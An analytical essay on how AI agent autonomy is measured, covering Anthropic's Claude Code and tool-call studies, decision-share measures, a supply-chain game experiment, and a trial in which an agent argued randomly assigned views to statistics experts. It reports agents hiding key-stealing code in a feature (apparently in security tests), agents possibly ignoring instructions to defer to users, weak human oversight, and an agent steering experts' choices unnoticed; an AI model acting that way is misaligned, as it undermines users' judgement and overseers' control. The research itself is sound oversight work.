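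Even a reliable count of stops would not show whether the agent stopped at the right moments. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before acting, may affect the numbers. An agent that asks ten trivial questions and then deletes a database unprompted would score well on such a count. In a better test, reviewers would mark the points in a session where a careful colleague would have asked, then count the missed questions and the needless ones.

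How often an agent stops also affects turn duration. If Claude works for 20 minutes, asks whether to continue, is told "yes" and works for 20 more, the record contains two 20-minute turns. If Claude had not asked, the record would contain one 40-minute turn. An increase in the length of the longest turns could therefore come partly from agents asking less often.

### Scoring tool calls one at a time

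Claude rated the autonomy and risk of 998,481 tool calls, randomly sampled from the public API, on scales from 1 to 10. Low autonomy means the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy means it is operating independently. A risk of 1 means an error would have no consequences, and a 10 means the action could cause substantial harm. The table gives the average scores for five groups of similar calls.

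| Group of similar tool calls | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys inside a software feature | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that a computer system is healthy | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Few groups scored high on both dimensions, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest were security tests. It couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

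Claude also judged the circumstances of each call. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% (about 8,000 calls) appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

Using a model as the judge let Anthropic rate a million calls without anyone reading customers' data, but it leaves outsiders little to check. Anthropic gave Claude no rigid criteria for each level, so that it could consider factors nobody had anticipated. As a result, a score of 6 has no fixed meaning, and Anthropic recommends using the scores only to compare actions. The autonomy scale also combines who decided on an action with whether anyone supervised it. Anthropic checked Claude's judgements of human involvement by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it said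 no human was involved. However, it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for instance when a person's message appeared in a record only because the agent was moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

These figures are upper bounds only on the human involvement that Claude could see. A company might have staff read every email its agent drafts before its own software sends them, and the API record would not show it. Conversely, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, identified six business platforms on which an email or a database change can start an agent that then works without a person. The true share of actions that a person reviews at some stage could therefore be above or below 73%.

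Rating calls separately causes a different problem, because a sequence of calls can be much riskier than the average of its steps. Claude could read the conversation leading up to a call, but Anthropic couldn't connect the calls into a whole job. For example, copying a customer list into a working folder is reversible, and so is the setting that makes the folder public. But once someone has downloaded the list, the exposure can't be undone.

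The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Suppose one coding agent makes 900 supervised calls, and ten other agents make ten unsupervised calls each. A person then supervises 90% of the calls but only one of the 11 agents. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, and an agent doing that work may edit files hundreds of times. "73% of calls" therefore does not mean "73% of agents".

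Comparisons within the sample are somewhat more reliable. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and that experienced users, who supervise less closely, may account for more of the complex tasks. If so, people supervise individual actions least on the tasks where mistakes may be hardest to spot.

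### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from its Claude Code data that a "significant deployment overhang" exists, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI make a similar argument. All three companies sell agents and benefit if customers delegate more, so the evidence deserves scrutiny.

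Part of the evidence for an overhang is the smooth growth of the longest turns. If capability alone determined autonomy, Anthropic reasons, turn length would jump with each new model. It rose steadily instead, which suggests that users were gradually making use of abilities the models already had. But Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which softens jumps, and people don't all switch models on the same day. Anthropic also says it improves the product daily, which would produce a smooth rise even without an overhang. Later data look less smooth. The newsletter Latent Space observed that turn length recovered from its early-2026 dip when Opus 4.6 came out. In Jellyfish Research's data, the 99.9th percentile of turn length for Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after people began using it, then settled near 90, within the range of the previous model.

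The other part comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is good evidence that staff could intervene less without getting worse results, but weaker evidence of an overhang, because neither figure measures a gap between capability and autonomy. Anthropic also released new models in those months, so staff may have supervised less because the models improved, in which case autonomy was keeping up with capability.

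Anthropic then compares its data with METR's 50% time horizon, which was estimated at nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's tests involve no human interaction or real consequences, and its time horizon measures human working time, while a turn is measured in elapsed time. It still concludes that together the figures suggest people give models less latitude than they can handle.

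That conclusion understates the caveat. An agent seven times as fast as a person would take about 43 minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours, so the difference in speed could explain the entire apparent gap. The short median is not evidence that users withhold autonomy, since an agent may finish in 45 seconds because the user asked for a one-line change. A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs, so people who don't give those jobs to an agent may be judging its ability correctly.

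A fairer comparison would measure both sides in human time. Johnston and colleagues estimated how long an experienced person would need for the tasks people gave to Codex. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. Such fast growth fits the idea that people had been asking for less than the agents could do, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the agents got better. The estimates come from a model and rest on a 0.1% sample of individual users who had allowed their queries to be used for training, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). Submitting a long task also doesn't mean that the agent finished it or worked alone.

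Some of the best evidence that agents have unused capacity concerns the limits on people's time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input.

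An idle agent may not have been able to carry on, however, because it had finished its task or needed an answer that only its user could give. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) also points out that the company's paper never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Scarce attention may even reduce the overhang in an undesirable way, because people who can't keep up with their agents may let them act unsupervised before anyone has established that this is safe.

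SWE-chat gives reasons for caution about granting agents more autonomy. Developers saved only 59% of the code that agents produced, and they pushed back in nearly half of all prompts. The saved code contained 0.47 newly introduced security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when agents wrote more than 99% of it, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote it together and 0.12 when people wrote it all. Less supervision didn't necessarily cause the weaknesses, because projects that people hand over entirely to an agent may differ from the rest. But the figures cast doubt on the idea that agents could generally do without the supervision they get.

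The 97% approval rate could be evidence for or against an overhang. If users read the prompts carefully, the agent was right nearly every time and most of the approvals were unnecessary, which would suggest an overhang. If they clicked without reading, the agents already had most of the autonomy that their settings were meant to withhold, and the overhang in practice is smaller than it appears from the settings.

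An experiment could provide better evidence than any of these records. Researchers could give the same agent the same realistic tasks and randomly assign users either to approve each consequential action or to let the agent run. They would then compare finished work, serious mistakes and the time people spent, including on repairs. If both groups got equal results, at a success rate the users would accept in their own jobs, that would be direct evidence of an overhang for those tasks. The results could easily differ between test repairs, where running the tests exposes most errors, and legal or medical work, where checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it.

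## Counting who makes the decisions

A coding agent's log records commands, approvals and interruptions, but not choices. If a user types "make this page load faster" and the agent shrinks the images, the log shows the commands that shrank them, but not the other ways to speed up the page or whose idea it was to shrink the images. Anyone measuring decision autonomy therefore has to work out who decided what. The oldest method avoids this problem by setting in advance how much say each party has.

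### Shares of decision-making power

Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed that method in 1999 for programs that work in groups. *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions* (Barber and Martin, 2002) defines an agent's degree of autonomy over a goal as the degree to which deciding how to pursue that goal is free from intervention by any other agent, including people.

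According to Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, an agent that decides alone has complete autonomy on this measure, and an agent with no part in the decision has none. When an agent shares the decision, its autonomy shrinks as the number of deciders grows. As a formula,

autonomy over a goal = the agent's decision-making power / the total decision-making power.

Barber, Martin and Graser (2002), in slides also titled *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, draw the result as a line from 0 to 1, with obeying orders at one end, consensus in the middle and planning alone at the other.

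Suppose an office is replacing its laptops and divides the job between an agent and three people.

| Goal | Who decides how to pursue it | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a suitable model | Agent, office manager and head of IT, equally | 1/3 |
| Stay within the budget | Finance director | 0 |
| Get the laptops delivered | Agent | 1 |

If the office manager's vote on the model counted double, the agent's share would fall to 1/4.

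An overall figure for the agent is harder to justify. In *Towards a set of Measures for Evaluating Software Agent Autonomy*, Alonso, Fuertes and colleagues report that Barber and Martin mentioned taking the mean or the sum over all goals but left this outside their study. Here the mean is 0.44 and the sum is 1.33. The sum rises whenever someone gives the agent another task to do by itself. The mean gives delivery as much weight as the budget. It would fall to 0.2 if the budget had a weight of 6, the model 3 and delivery 1.

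Barber and Martin use a thermostat to illustrate the difficulty. It keeps a room within a temperature range by itself but doesn't choose the temperature. They argue that people who disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous really disagree about which goal matters more, maintaining the temperature or choosing it. That seems right, and it is a good reason to report autonomy separately for each goal.

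The method also separates deciding from acting. *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change* (Martin and Barber, 2006) describes each arrangement with three lists: who makes the decisions, which goals the decisions are about, and who must carry them out. An agent that buys a laptop someone else specified is on the third list but not the first. Martin and Barber call such an agent "command-driven", and its share is 0 even if nobody has to approve the purchase.

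An agent that picks the laptop and then waits for a person to click "buy" is harder to score. The agent's share is 1/2 if the person counts as an equal decider and 1 if the person doesn't count. Neither is quite right, because the person can block a choice but can't make a different one. Martin and Barber left veto power and sign-off requirements to future work. This omission matters more now that approving or refusing an agent's proposals is a standard way to supervise it.

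An agent's share of the votes can also differ from its share of the power. Suppose the office manager has three votes, the agent and the head of IT have two each, and four votes are enough to win. Any two of them can outvote the third, so all three have equal power, although the agent has only 29% of the votes.

The measure also doesn't count every kind of influence. Barber and Martin distinguish changing an agent's surroundings, changing its beliefs and determining its tasks, and they treat the last as the main kind of intervention. They do so because no agent can be free of all influence, and because a superior who assigns a task doesn't need to convince the agent that it is worth doing. If the head of IT wrongly told the agent that one brand breaks easily, the agent might drop that brand, but the agent's share would stay the same. This simplification makes the measure usable, but an agent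 with a high share may still be under a lot of outside influence.

### Planning and execution in Claude Code

The user and the agent each make some of the decisions in a coding session, but no one assigns these in advance. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) therefore divides the decisions between user and agent afterward. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

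A classifier, which is a language model with instructions for sorting, goes through each session and lists all the meaningful decisions. It then sorts them into two kinds. Planning decisions settle what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions settle which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use and which commands to run. Finally, the classifier credits each decision to the user or to Claude. Each session ends up with two figures:

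user's planning share = planning decisions credited to the user / all planning decisions

user's execution share = execution decisions credited to the user / all execution decisions.

The decisions in the request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts might be counted as follows. The user decided what to do and implied that the work would be done when the tests passed. Claude chose the approach, which was to repair the code and leave the tests alone. It also chose which file to edit, what to write and which commands to run. On this reading, the user made two of the three planning decisions and none of the three execution decisions.

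Anthropic found a similar pattern. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session has only about four turns, so people did most of the planning in a few messages.

The 20% depends partly on how Anthropic separated planning from execution. The study counts the choice of programming language as execution, but many programmers would consider it part of planning, since changing the language later can mean rewriting everything. If Claude usually makes that choice, counting it as planning would lower the user's share of planning decisions. Anthropic summarizes the split as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it, and "how" includes some decisions that are hard to reverse.

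The averages also cover only sessions in which a person takes part. Claude Code can run without one, for example when another program starts it, and Anthropic acknowledges that excluding these runs leaves out a substantial share of activity. In those runs, a person may have made all the planning decisions beforehand or hardly any, and the 70% figure does not show which is more common.

### Do acting and deciding rise together?

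Anthropic also counted how many actions, such as reading a file or running a command, Claude took after each prompt. The average was around 10, though some prompts led to more than 100. Claude tended to take more actions per prompt in sessions where it made more of the decisions. It took about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

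The comparison is a little lopsided, because one group is users who kept control of execution and the other is users who gave up control of planning. People usually leave execution to Claude, so both groups are unusual, though in different ways. Even so, the number of actions only doubles from one group to the other. It can vary far more than that between single prompts, so who makes the decisions probably explains a modest part of how much an agent does.

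The size of the job could produce the link by itself. A request for a whole website leaves open what the pages should contain and gives Claude many files to write, while a request for a different button colour leaves almost nothing open and needs one edit. The two users may be equally willing to delegate, but Claude would still make more decisions and take more actions on the website. Comparing requests of similar size would show how much of the link remains.

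Actions per prompt is also an imperfect measure of action autonomy, since a chain of 16 actions might include 16 approvals or none. To find out whether agents have more decision autonomy when their actions don't need approval, Anthropic would have to compare the share of decisions agents make in sessions with and without automatic approval. Anthropic describes the new measures as a complement to its earlier ones, which were based on the length of turns and counts of automatic approvals.

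The amount Claude does per prompt also varies with the user's skill. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to check, and which of the two tended to correct the other. In typical novice sessions, a prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions.

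Most of that gap seems to come from differences in the tasks and the users. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over four steps that compounds to about 41% more, whereas the unadjusted figures differ by 140%. The remaining difference still suggests that an agent may do more between prompts because its user has decided more. A user can settle many choices in one precise request and give Claude a long list of things to do without asking. That would raise action autonomy and lower decision autonomy, which is the opposite of the pattern in the 8-versus-16 comparison.

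### Weights, silences and the classifier

The shares count every listed decision equally. Suppose a user chooses an app's name, colours and welcome message, while Claude decides to store customers' passwords unencrypted. The user has made three of the four decisions, but most people would say Claude made the important one.

A count of decisions can also understate a person's contribution, because it doesn't measure the quality of their decisions. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python, but who tells Claude exactly which rules a Python script must enforce when it reconciles accounts, and catches an unusual case that the script gets wrong. Claude might make forty decisions about the code and the accountant three, yet the script is useful because of those three. In the study, sessions with users whom Claude rated as novices reached "verified success", which requires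 hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for similar work by users rated intermediate or higher. The quality of the users' decisions probably accounts for some of this difference.

A researcher could weight each decision by how hard it would be to reverse, or by how many later choices depend on it. But the weights would be estimates, and less reliable than the count. A simpler remedy would be to report the shares separately for decisions that are hard to undo.

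Choices that nobody mentions are a more serious problem, because the classifier works from the content of the session. Claude may write dates in the American format or leave out a check for empty files without comment and without considering an alternative. A programmer reading the code would recognise these as choices, but they are easy to miss in a list of decisions. If a session has ten listed planning decisions, seven of them the user's, and Claude made five more without mentioning them, the user's share is 7 of 15, or 47%, not 70%.

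Users also make choices without stating them, such as keeping a finished page's layout because they like it. But the agent writes most of the code, and every line involves a choice, so omitting unstated choices probably understates the agent's share. The classifier's task covers only "meaningful" decisions, which justifies some omissions, such as variable names, but leaves the classifier to judge which decisions are meaningful.

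The classifier is a language model, and Anthropic doesn't assume its output is correct. It reports that its classifiers' labels correlate with independent records in the expected directions and agree with a stronger reference model on most sessions. In one quite convincing check, the automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that a classifier had labelled as creating or modifying code.

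But that check concerns what kind of work a session contained, not who made the decisions. Automatic records can prove that a file changed but not whose idea the change was. Agreement with another model is limited evidence, because both models could share a bias, such as attributing to the user any idea that the user later praised. Agreement on "the majority" of sessions could also still mean many disagreements.

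Anthropic replies that such classifiers are hard to validate at scale, and that coding sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct. That is a fair point about outsiders reading a transcript, but the people in the session know more. Researchers could ask users, right after they finish, which of the listed decisions they remember making. They could also give volunteers a script that specifies who makes each decision, then test whether the classifier identifies them correctly. Neither method would show whether a decision credited to a person was really theirs if the agent had suggested it, but both could catch clear misattributions.

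### Scoring an agent by its tasks

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* tries to avoid relying on a model's judgement altogether by counting tasks that the software records as it runs. Supply chain researchers in Denmark and Canada developed the framework so that a company could monitor an agent's autonomy continuously.

It describes three ways an agent can share a task with a person or another system. In delegation, one hands a task to the other to complete independently. In consultation, the agent keeps the task but asks for knowledge, preferences or approval before continuing. In collaboration, the two plan or carry out the task together. The score uses only delegation and consultation.

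Delegation is the basis for measuring "autonomous initiative", which concerns where tasks come from. If *N* is the number of tasks and *N*ᵢ is the number that the agent created itself, usually by breaking a larger goal into parts, the initiative rate is

IR = *N*ᵢ / *N*.

Consultation is the basis for "decision control", which concerns how often the agent depends on someone else once it has a task. If the agent consulted someone on *N*꜀ of the tasks, the consultation rate is

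CR = *N*꜀ / *N*.

Both rates run from 0 to 1. A high consultation rate means less autonomy, so the formula for the autonomy score subtracts it from 1:

AS = *w*₁ × IR + *w*₂ × (1 − CR).

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ can't be negative and must add up to 1. The paper suggests that a company might give more weight to initiative where independent planning is important, and to consultation in safety-critical or heavily regulated work.

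Suppose an office manager gives an agent three tasks: compare laptops, check the warranties and place the order. The agent creates three more for itself, such as finding out which ports the office's screens need, and consults the manager on two of the six. Its initiative rate is 3/6 = 0.5 and its consultation rate is 2/6 = 0.33. The score combines the initiative rate with one minus the consultation rate, so with equal weights it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.58.

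If the agent does exactly the same work but writes a more detailed to-do list, splitting each of its own three tasks into three, it has 12 tasks, nine of which it created. It still consults the manager on two. The initiative rate rises to 0.75, the consultation rate falls to 0.17, and the score rises to 0.79. The agent decides how finely to divide its work, although the paper presents tasks as a unit that allows consistent comparison across different systems.

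The score can also overstate the autonomy of an obedient agent. If an agent receives every task from someone else and carries them all out without asking a question, its initiative rate and consultation rate are both 0. With equal weights, it scores 0.5, halfway up the scale. On Barber and Martin's measure, the same agent is command-driven and scores 0. The scores differ because half of the autonomy score depends on how rarely an agent asks, whether or not it had anything to decide.

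Despite its name, decision control includes some action autonomy, because requests for approval, preferences and knowledge all count equally toward the consultation rate. A request for knowledge may not reduce either kind of autonomy, since an agent can ask which ports a screen has and then choose the laptop on its own.

Joint work, by contrast, has no term of its own in the formula. If the manager and the agent draw up a shortlist together and the agent never formally asks for a consultation, the shortlist counts as a task the agent completed without help. The paper describes collaboration as a possible addition to later versions. For now, the score would be better suited to an agent that works alone and occasionally asks questions than to one that works alongside its user.

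### The beer distribution game

The researchers tried out the score in the beer distribution game, a simulation that business schools have used for decades to teach supply chains. In the game, customers buy from a retailer, which orders from a wholesaler, which orders from a distributor, which orders from a factory. Each company tries to hold enough stock without holding too much. Orders and deliveries take time, so small changes in what customers buy tend to grow into large swings further up the chain. Economists call this the bullwhip effect.

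An agent built on a language model ran each of the four companies for ten simulated weeks. Each company started with 16 units, and weekly customer demand varied between 2 and 12. A unit in stock cost €1, and a unit that a company owed but couldn't deliver cost €2. An order took two weeks to reach the supplier, and the goods took another two weeks to arrive.

The researchers varied autonomy by giving the agents one of five sets of instructions, modelled on the user roles in Feng and colleagues' levels. The lowest level put the user in charge of all decisions and plans, while the highest required the agent to solve every problem without the user. The researchers changed the instructions for one company at a time and kept the other three at the middle level. They ran twelve games for each combination of level and company, or 240 in total.

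They then fitted a straight line to each company's costs and autonomy scores. The third column below gives the slope, the predicted change in cost if the score went from 0 to 1. The p-value is the probability of finding a slope at least that steep if there were no real relationship.

| Company | Average cost | Slope | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€196 | 0.167 |
| Distributor | €211 | −€211 | 0.028 |
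| Wholesaler | €190 | +€60 | 0.573 |
| Retailer | €157 | +€68 | 0.018 |

Higher scores went with lower costs at the two companies furthest from the customer and with higher costs at the two nearest. The slopes are for a one-point difference in score, but no agent scored below 0.33, so the actual effects are smaller. A score 0.1 higher went with costs about €21 lower for the distributor and €7 higher for the retailer.

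Only the distributor and the retailer have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing four companies gives four chances of a false positive, and a standard correction would lower the threshold to 0.0125, which neither company meets. The researchers also combined all the data and found that the slope rose by about €110 with each step towards the customer (p = 0.015). This is better evidence for the split because it tests the whole pattern at once. The paper still describes the link between autonomy and cost as weak, which seems right.

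The paper explains the split by arguing that companies far from the customer face more uncertainty, so an agent there benefits from freedom to plan, while companies near the customer may benefit from closer human oversight. The second claim is hard to accept because the "user" in the game was a simple function that approved every request. This was a sensible way to test a counter, since it let the researchers count consultations without influencing what the agents did. But no agent received any advice, correction or refusal, so the retailer's lower costs at lower scores can't have come from human judgement. One possible cause is that the wording of the instructions made the agents order more cautiously.

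A growing pile of unfilled orders could also have caused the low scores, because it gives an agent more reason to ask for help, and asking lowers its score. High costs would then go with low scores even if autonomy had no effect on cost. The paper reports that agents further from the customer generally consulted more and links this to uncertainty, so the explanation fits the factory and the distributor reasonably well. Comparing average costs across the five sets of instructions would avoid the problem, because the researchers assigned the instructions before each game began.

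The paper calls the game a test of construct validity, which means whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Costs are an odd way to test that, because the paper argues that autonomy is independent of capability and concerns how an agent makes decisions, not how well it makes them. On that view, we would expect a good measure of autonomy to be only weakly linked to cost, but a measure full of random noise would be too.

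A better test is whether agents scored higher when their instructions gave them more independence. The evidence is not encouraging. The researchers chose the five levels to cover as much of the scale as possible, but the average score was 0.83 and few runs scored low. They acknowledge that instructions may not fully control a language model's autonomy, and that the narrow range suggests the experiment had limited sensitivity. The agents may have ignored instructions to defer to the user, in which case the high scores were correct. Or the formula may give high scores too easily. Each agent began with three tasks that it couldn't delete. If no other tasks came from outside, an agent that wrote 27 more would have an initiative rate of 0.9, however closely it followed its instructions.

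### One score or several

The case for a combined score is mostly practical. A company with hundreds of agents can't study each one, but it can set a range for the score and investigate any agent whose score falls outside it. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* recommends this kind of monitoring because language models are unpredictable, and an agent that stayed within its range during testing may not do so later. The company also has to state what it cares about when it sets the weights. Without set weights, a manager comparing two columns of figures may weigh them differently from week to week.

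Even for monitoring, a combined score can miss an important change. Suppose an agent's initiative rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while its consultation rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If the score averages the initiative rate with one minus the consultation rate, it stays at 0.65 and triggers no alarm. Yet the agent now initiates far more of its own work and takes up much more of its supervisor's time. Separate limits on the two rates would catch both changes and would be no harder to automate.

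The beer game shows how an average can lose information. The paper doesn't give the weights behind the game's average of 0.83. If they were equal, the agents could have created every task themselves and consulted on about a third of them, or created about two-thirds of the tasks and never consulted anyone. A supervisor would want to handle these two cases differently, as with the two invented sessions that had the same average autonomy.

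Composite scores can also include measures that have little to do with autonomy. Alonso and colleagues build theirs from six measures, including how complex an agent's internal data is, how much memory its variables occupy and how often it updates them. Only one, the proportion of incoming messages that aren't orders, directly concerns other parties' control over the agent. A programmer could raise an agent's autonomy score on some of the other measures by tidying its code.

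Anthropic reported the planning and execution shares separately, and its main finding depends on that. In a session that follows the averages and has ten decisions of each kind, the person makes seven planning decisions and two execution decisions, or 45% of the total. With ten planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, the person makes 15 of 50, or 30%. Either combined figure would make it look as if people and agents shared the decisions fairly evenly or the agent made somewhat more of them, and would hide that people make most of the planning decisions and agents most of the execution decisions.

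*Goal and Responsibility Allocation in Sensible Agent-Based Systems*, an earlier paper by Barber, keeps more values separate. It describes software agents that have a distinct autonomy level for each goal, made up of four values: responsibility, commitment, independence and authority. An agent with ten goals would have 40 values, which is manageable for a program that adjusts its own role but too many for a person to watch. Software could check the values against their limits and show a human supervisor only the ones that have changed.

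## Decisions a person makes under the agent's influence

A count of decisions attributes each choice to whoever made the final decision. If an agent recommends a laptop and the office manager replies "fine, order that one", the manager has formally made the choice. But the manager may have wanted that laptop anyway, found the agent's argument convincing, or been ready to accept any reasonable suggestion.

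In Anthropic's count from coding transcripts, people made most of the planning decisions, but a transcript can't show what they would have chosen if the agent had suggested something else. The count therefore seems to support, but can't confirm, the usual assumption described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), that when experts hand work to an agent, the agent writes the code and gives advice while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

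### The counterfactual test

An agent's suggestion settles a decision if the person would have chosen differently had the agent favoured the other option. Nobody can observe this directly for a single decision, because the manager hears only one recommendation. Researchers can estimate it for a group by letting chance determine which option the agent favours. With two options, A and B,

influence = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B.

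Suppose 100 office managers each choose between two laptops, and the agent recommends A to 50 of them and B to the rest. If 35 managers in each group choose A, the influence is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, although most of the first group chose the laptop the agent recommended. If 45 managers in the first group and 10 in the second choose A, the influence is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

The test can be used even when a decision has no single right answer. Studies of overreliance on AI usually look at whether people accept wrong advice or reject right advice, so the researchers have to know which advice is right. But many professional decisions have more than one defensible answer, and an agent can settle those decisions without anyone making a mistake.

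### An agent with randomly assigned opinions

In the paper *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin applied the test to 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. All the participants had passed a test of causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. The most detailed press account of the set-up is *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

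Each of them used Claude Code to analyse data from Greenfields, an invented farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to roll the service out or discontinue it. To be worth keeping, the service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%, but the board hadn't defined productivity. To reach an estimate, the participants had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. The last column shows how often they chose the option their agent favoured.

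| Decision | One option | The other option | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | All farms equally | Larger producers count more | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes before and after enrolment | Compare farms directly, with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | The full membership | 81% |

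Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, which was enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

For every participant and every decision, a coin flip set the agent's "lean", the option it would favour. A fifth flip set its lean for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to treat the lean as its own view, raise it at the relevant point, and make the strongest case the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that no participant suspected the agent's opinions had been assigned.

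### From 86% to 72 points

Across the four analytical decisions, participants followed the agent's lean 86% of the time. Because a coin flip set the lean, an agent with no influence would have matched their choices about 50% of the time, whatever they preferred. For example, if all of them had favoured yield per hectare from the start, the agent would have leaned that way for about half of them.

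The measure of influence can be calculated from the 86%. About 86% of participants chose A when the agent leaned towards A, and about 14% chose A when it leaned towards B, since the other 86% followed it and chose B. The difference is 86 − 14 = 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 83. The difference would be the same if the two groups followed the agent at different rates that averaged 86%. For example, if 96% followed a lean towards A and 76% followed a lean towards B, it would be 96 − 24 = 72 points.

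If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the agent's lean determined 72% of the analytical decisions. In the other 28%, the participant would have made the same choice either way, and the lean set by the coin matched that choice half the time. Choices therefore matched the lean in 72% + 14% = 86% of decisions. The 凤凰网 headline that AI controls 86% of key decisions thus includes some that people would have made the same way under the opposite lean.

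Participants often had not stated a view that the agent could overturn. Cornelißen reports that the agent gave its opinion first in 77% of the decisions, and that in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

In 38 cases, the participant had stated a preference before the agent spoke. Participants switched sides 60% of the time when the agent then disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed, a difference Herdagdelen and colleagues put at 53 points. The difference across all decisions was 72 points, so stating a view first may have weakened the agent's influence but clearly didn't remove it. The comparison is rough, because 38 cases is a small sample and people who speak first may already be surer of themselves.

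One participant spent over 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before asking Claude to build the model. Claude wrote the code, then argued for different choices on two decisions. The participant answered, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

### The final recommendation

The agent's lean had a weaker effect on the recommendation itself. 凤凰网 reports that 54% of participants recommended a rollout when the agent favoured one and 36% when it opposed one. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate this effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), and estimate that the lean made people 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate (p = 0.110). Neither result is significant at the usual 0.05 level, but a trial of only 50 people could easily miss a real effect.

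By this stage, the agent had already exerted most of its influence. The four analytical leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An analyst whose estimate came out well above 4% had little left to decide. The 82% comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons, but the mechanism is plausible. A manager who questioned only the final recommendation would be checking the decision that the agent influenced least directly.

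### Whose decision it felt like

After the task, participants explained why they had made each choice, without access to the conversation. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Confidence did not indicate influence either. Participants who had followed every analytical lean averaged 71 on a confidence scale from 0 to 100, and those who had departed from at least one averaged 73.

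Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI only partly reveals its influence. The trial supports this conclusion and counts against any measure of decision autonomy that depends on users' own reports.

The result doesn't show that the participants were deceived about where their ideas came from. They were asked why they made each choice, and someone who learns a good reason from a textbook rarely cites the textbook when giving that reason. Nearly half also did not call the recommendation more their own. 凤凰网 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind describing the result as classic subliminal manipulation, which seems too strong for an agent that stated its opinion openly and argued for it honestly. Herdagdelen and colleagues are more careful and leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along.

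People also fail to notice this kind of influence when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price swayed the estate agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, as much as it swayed students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property's features and their own judgement.

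### Does expertise help?

Another Chinese report on the trial, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), says that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how far participants followed the agent. The trial was too small to detect modest differences, so expertise may still help a little.

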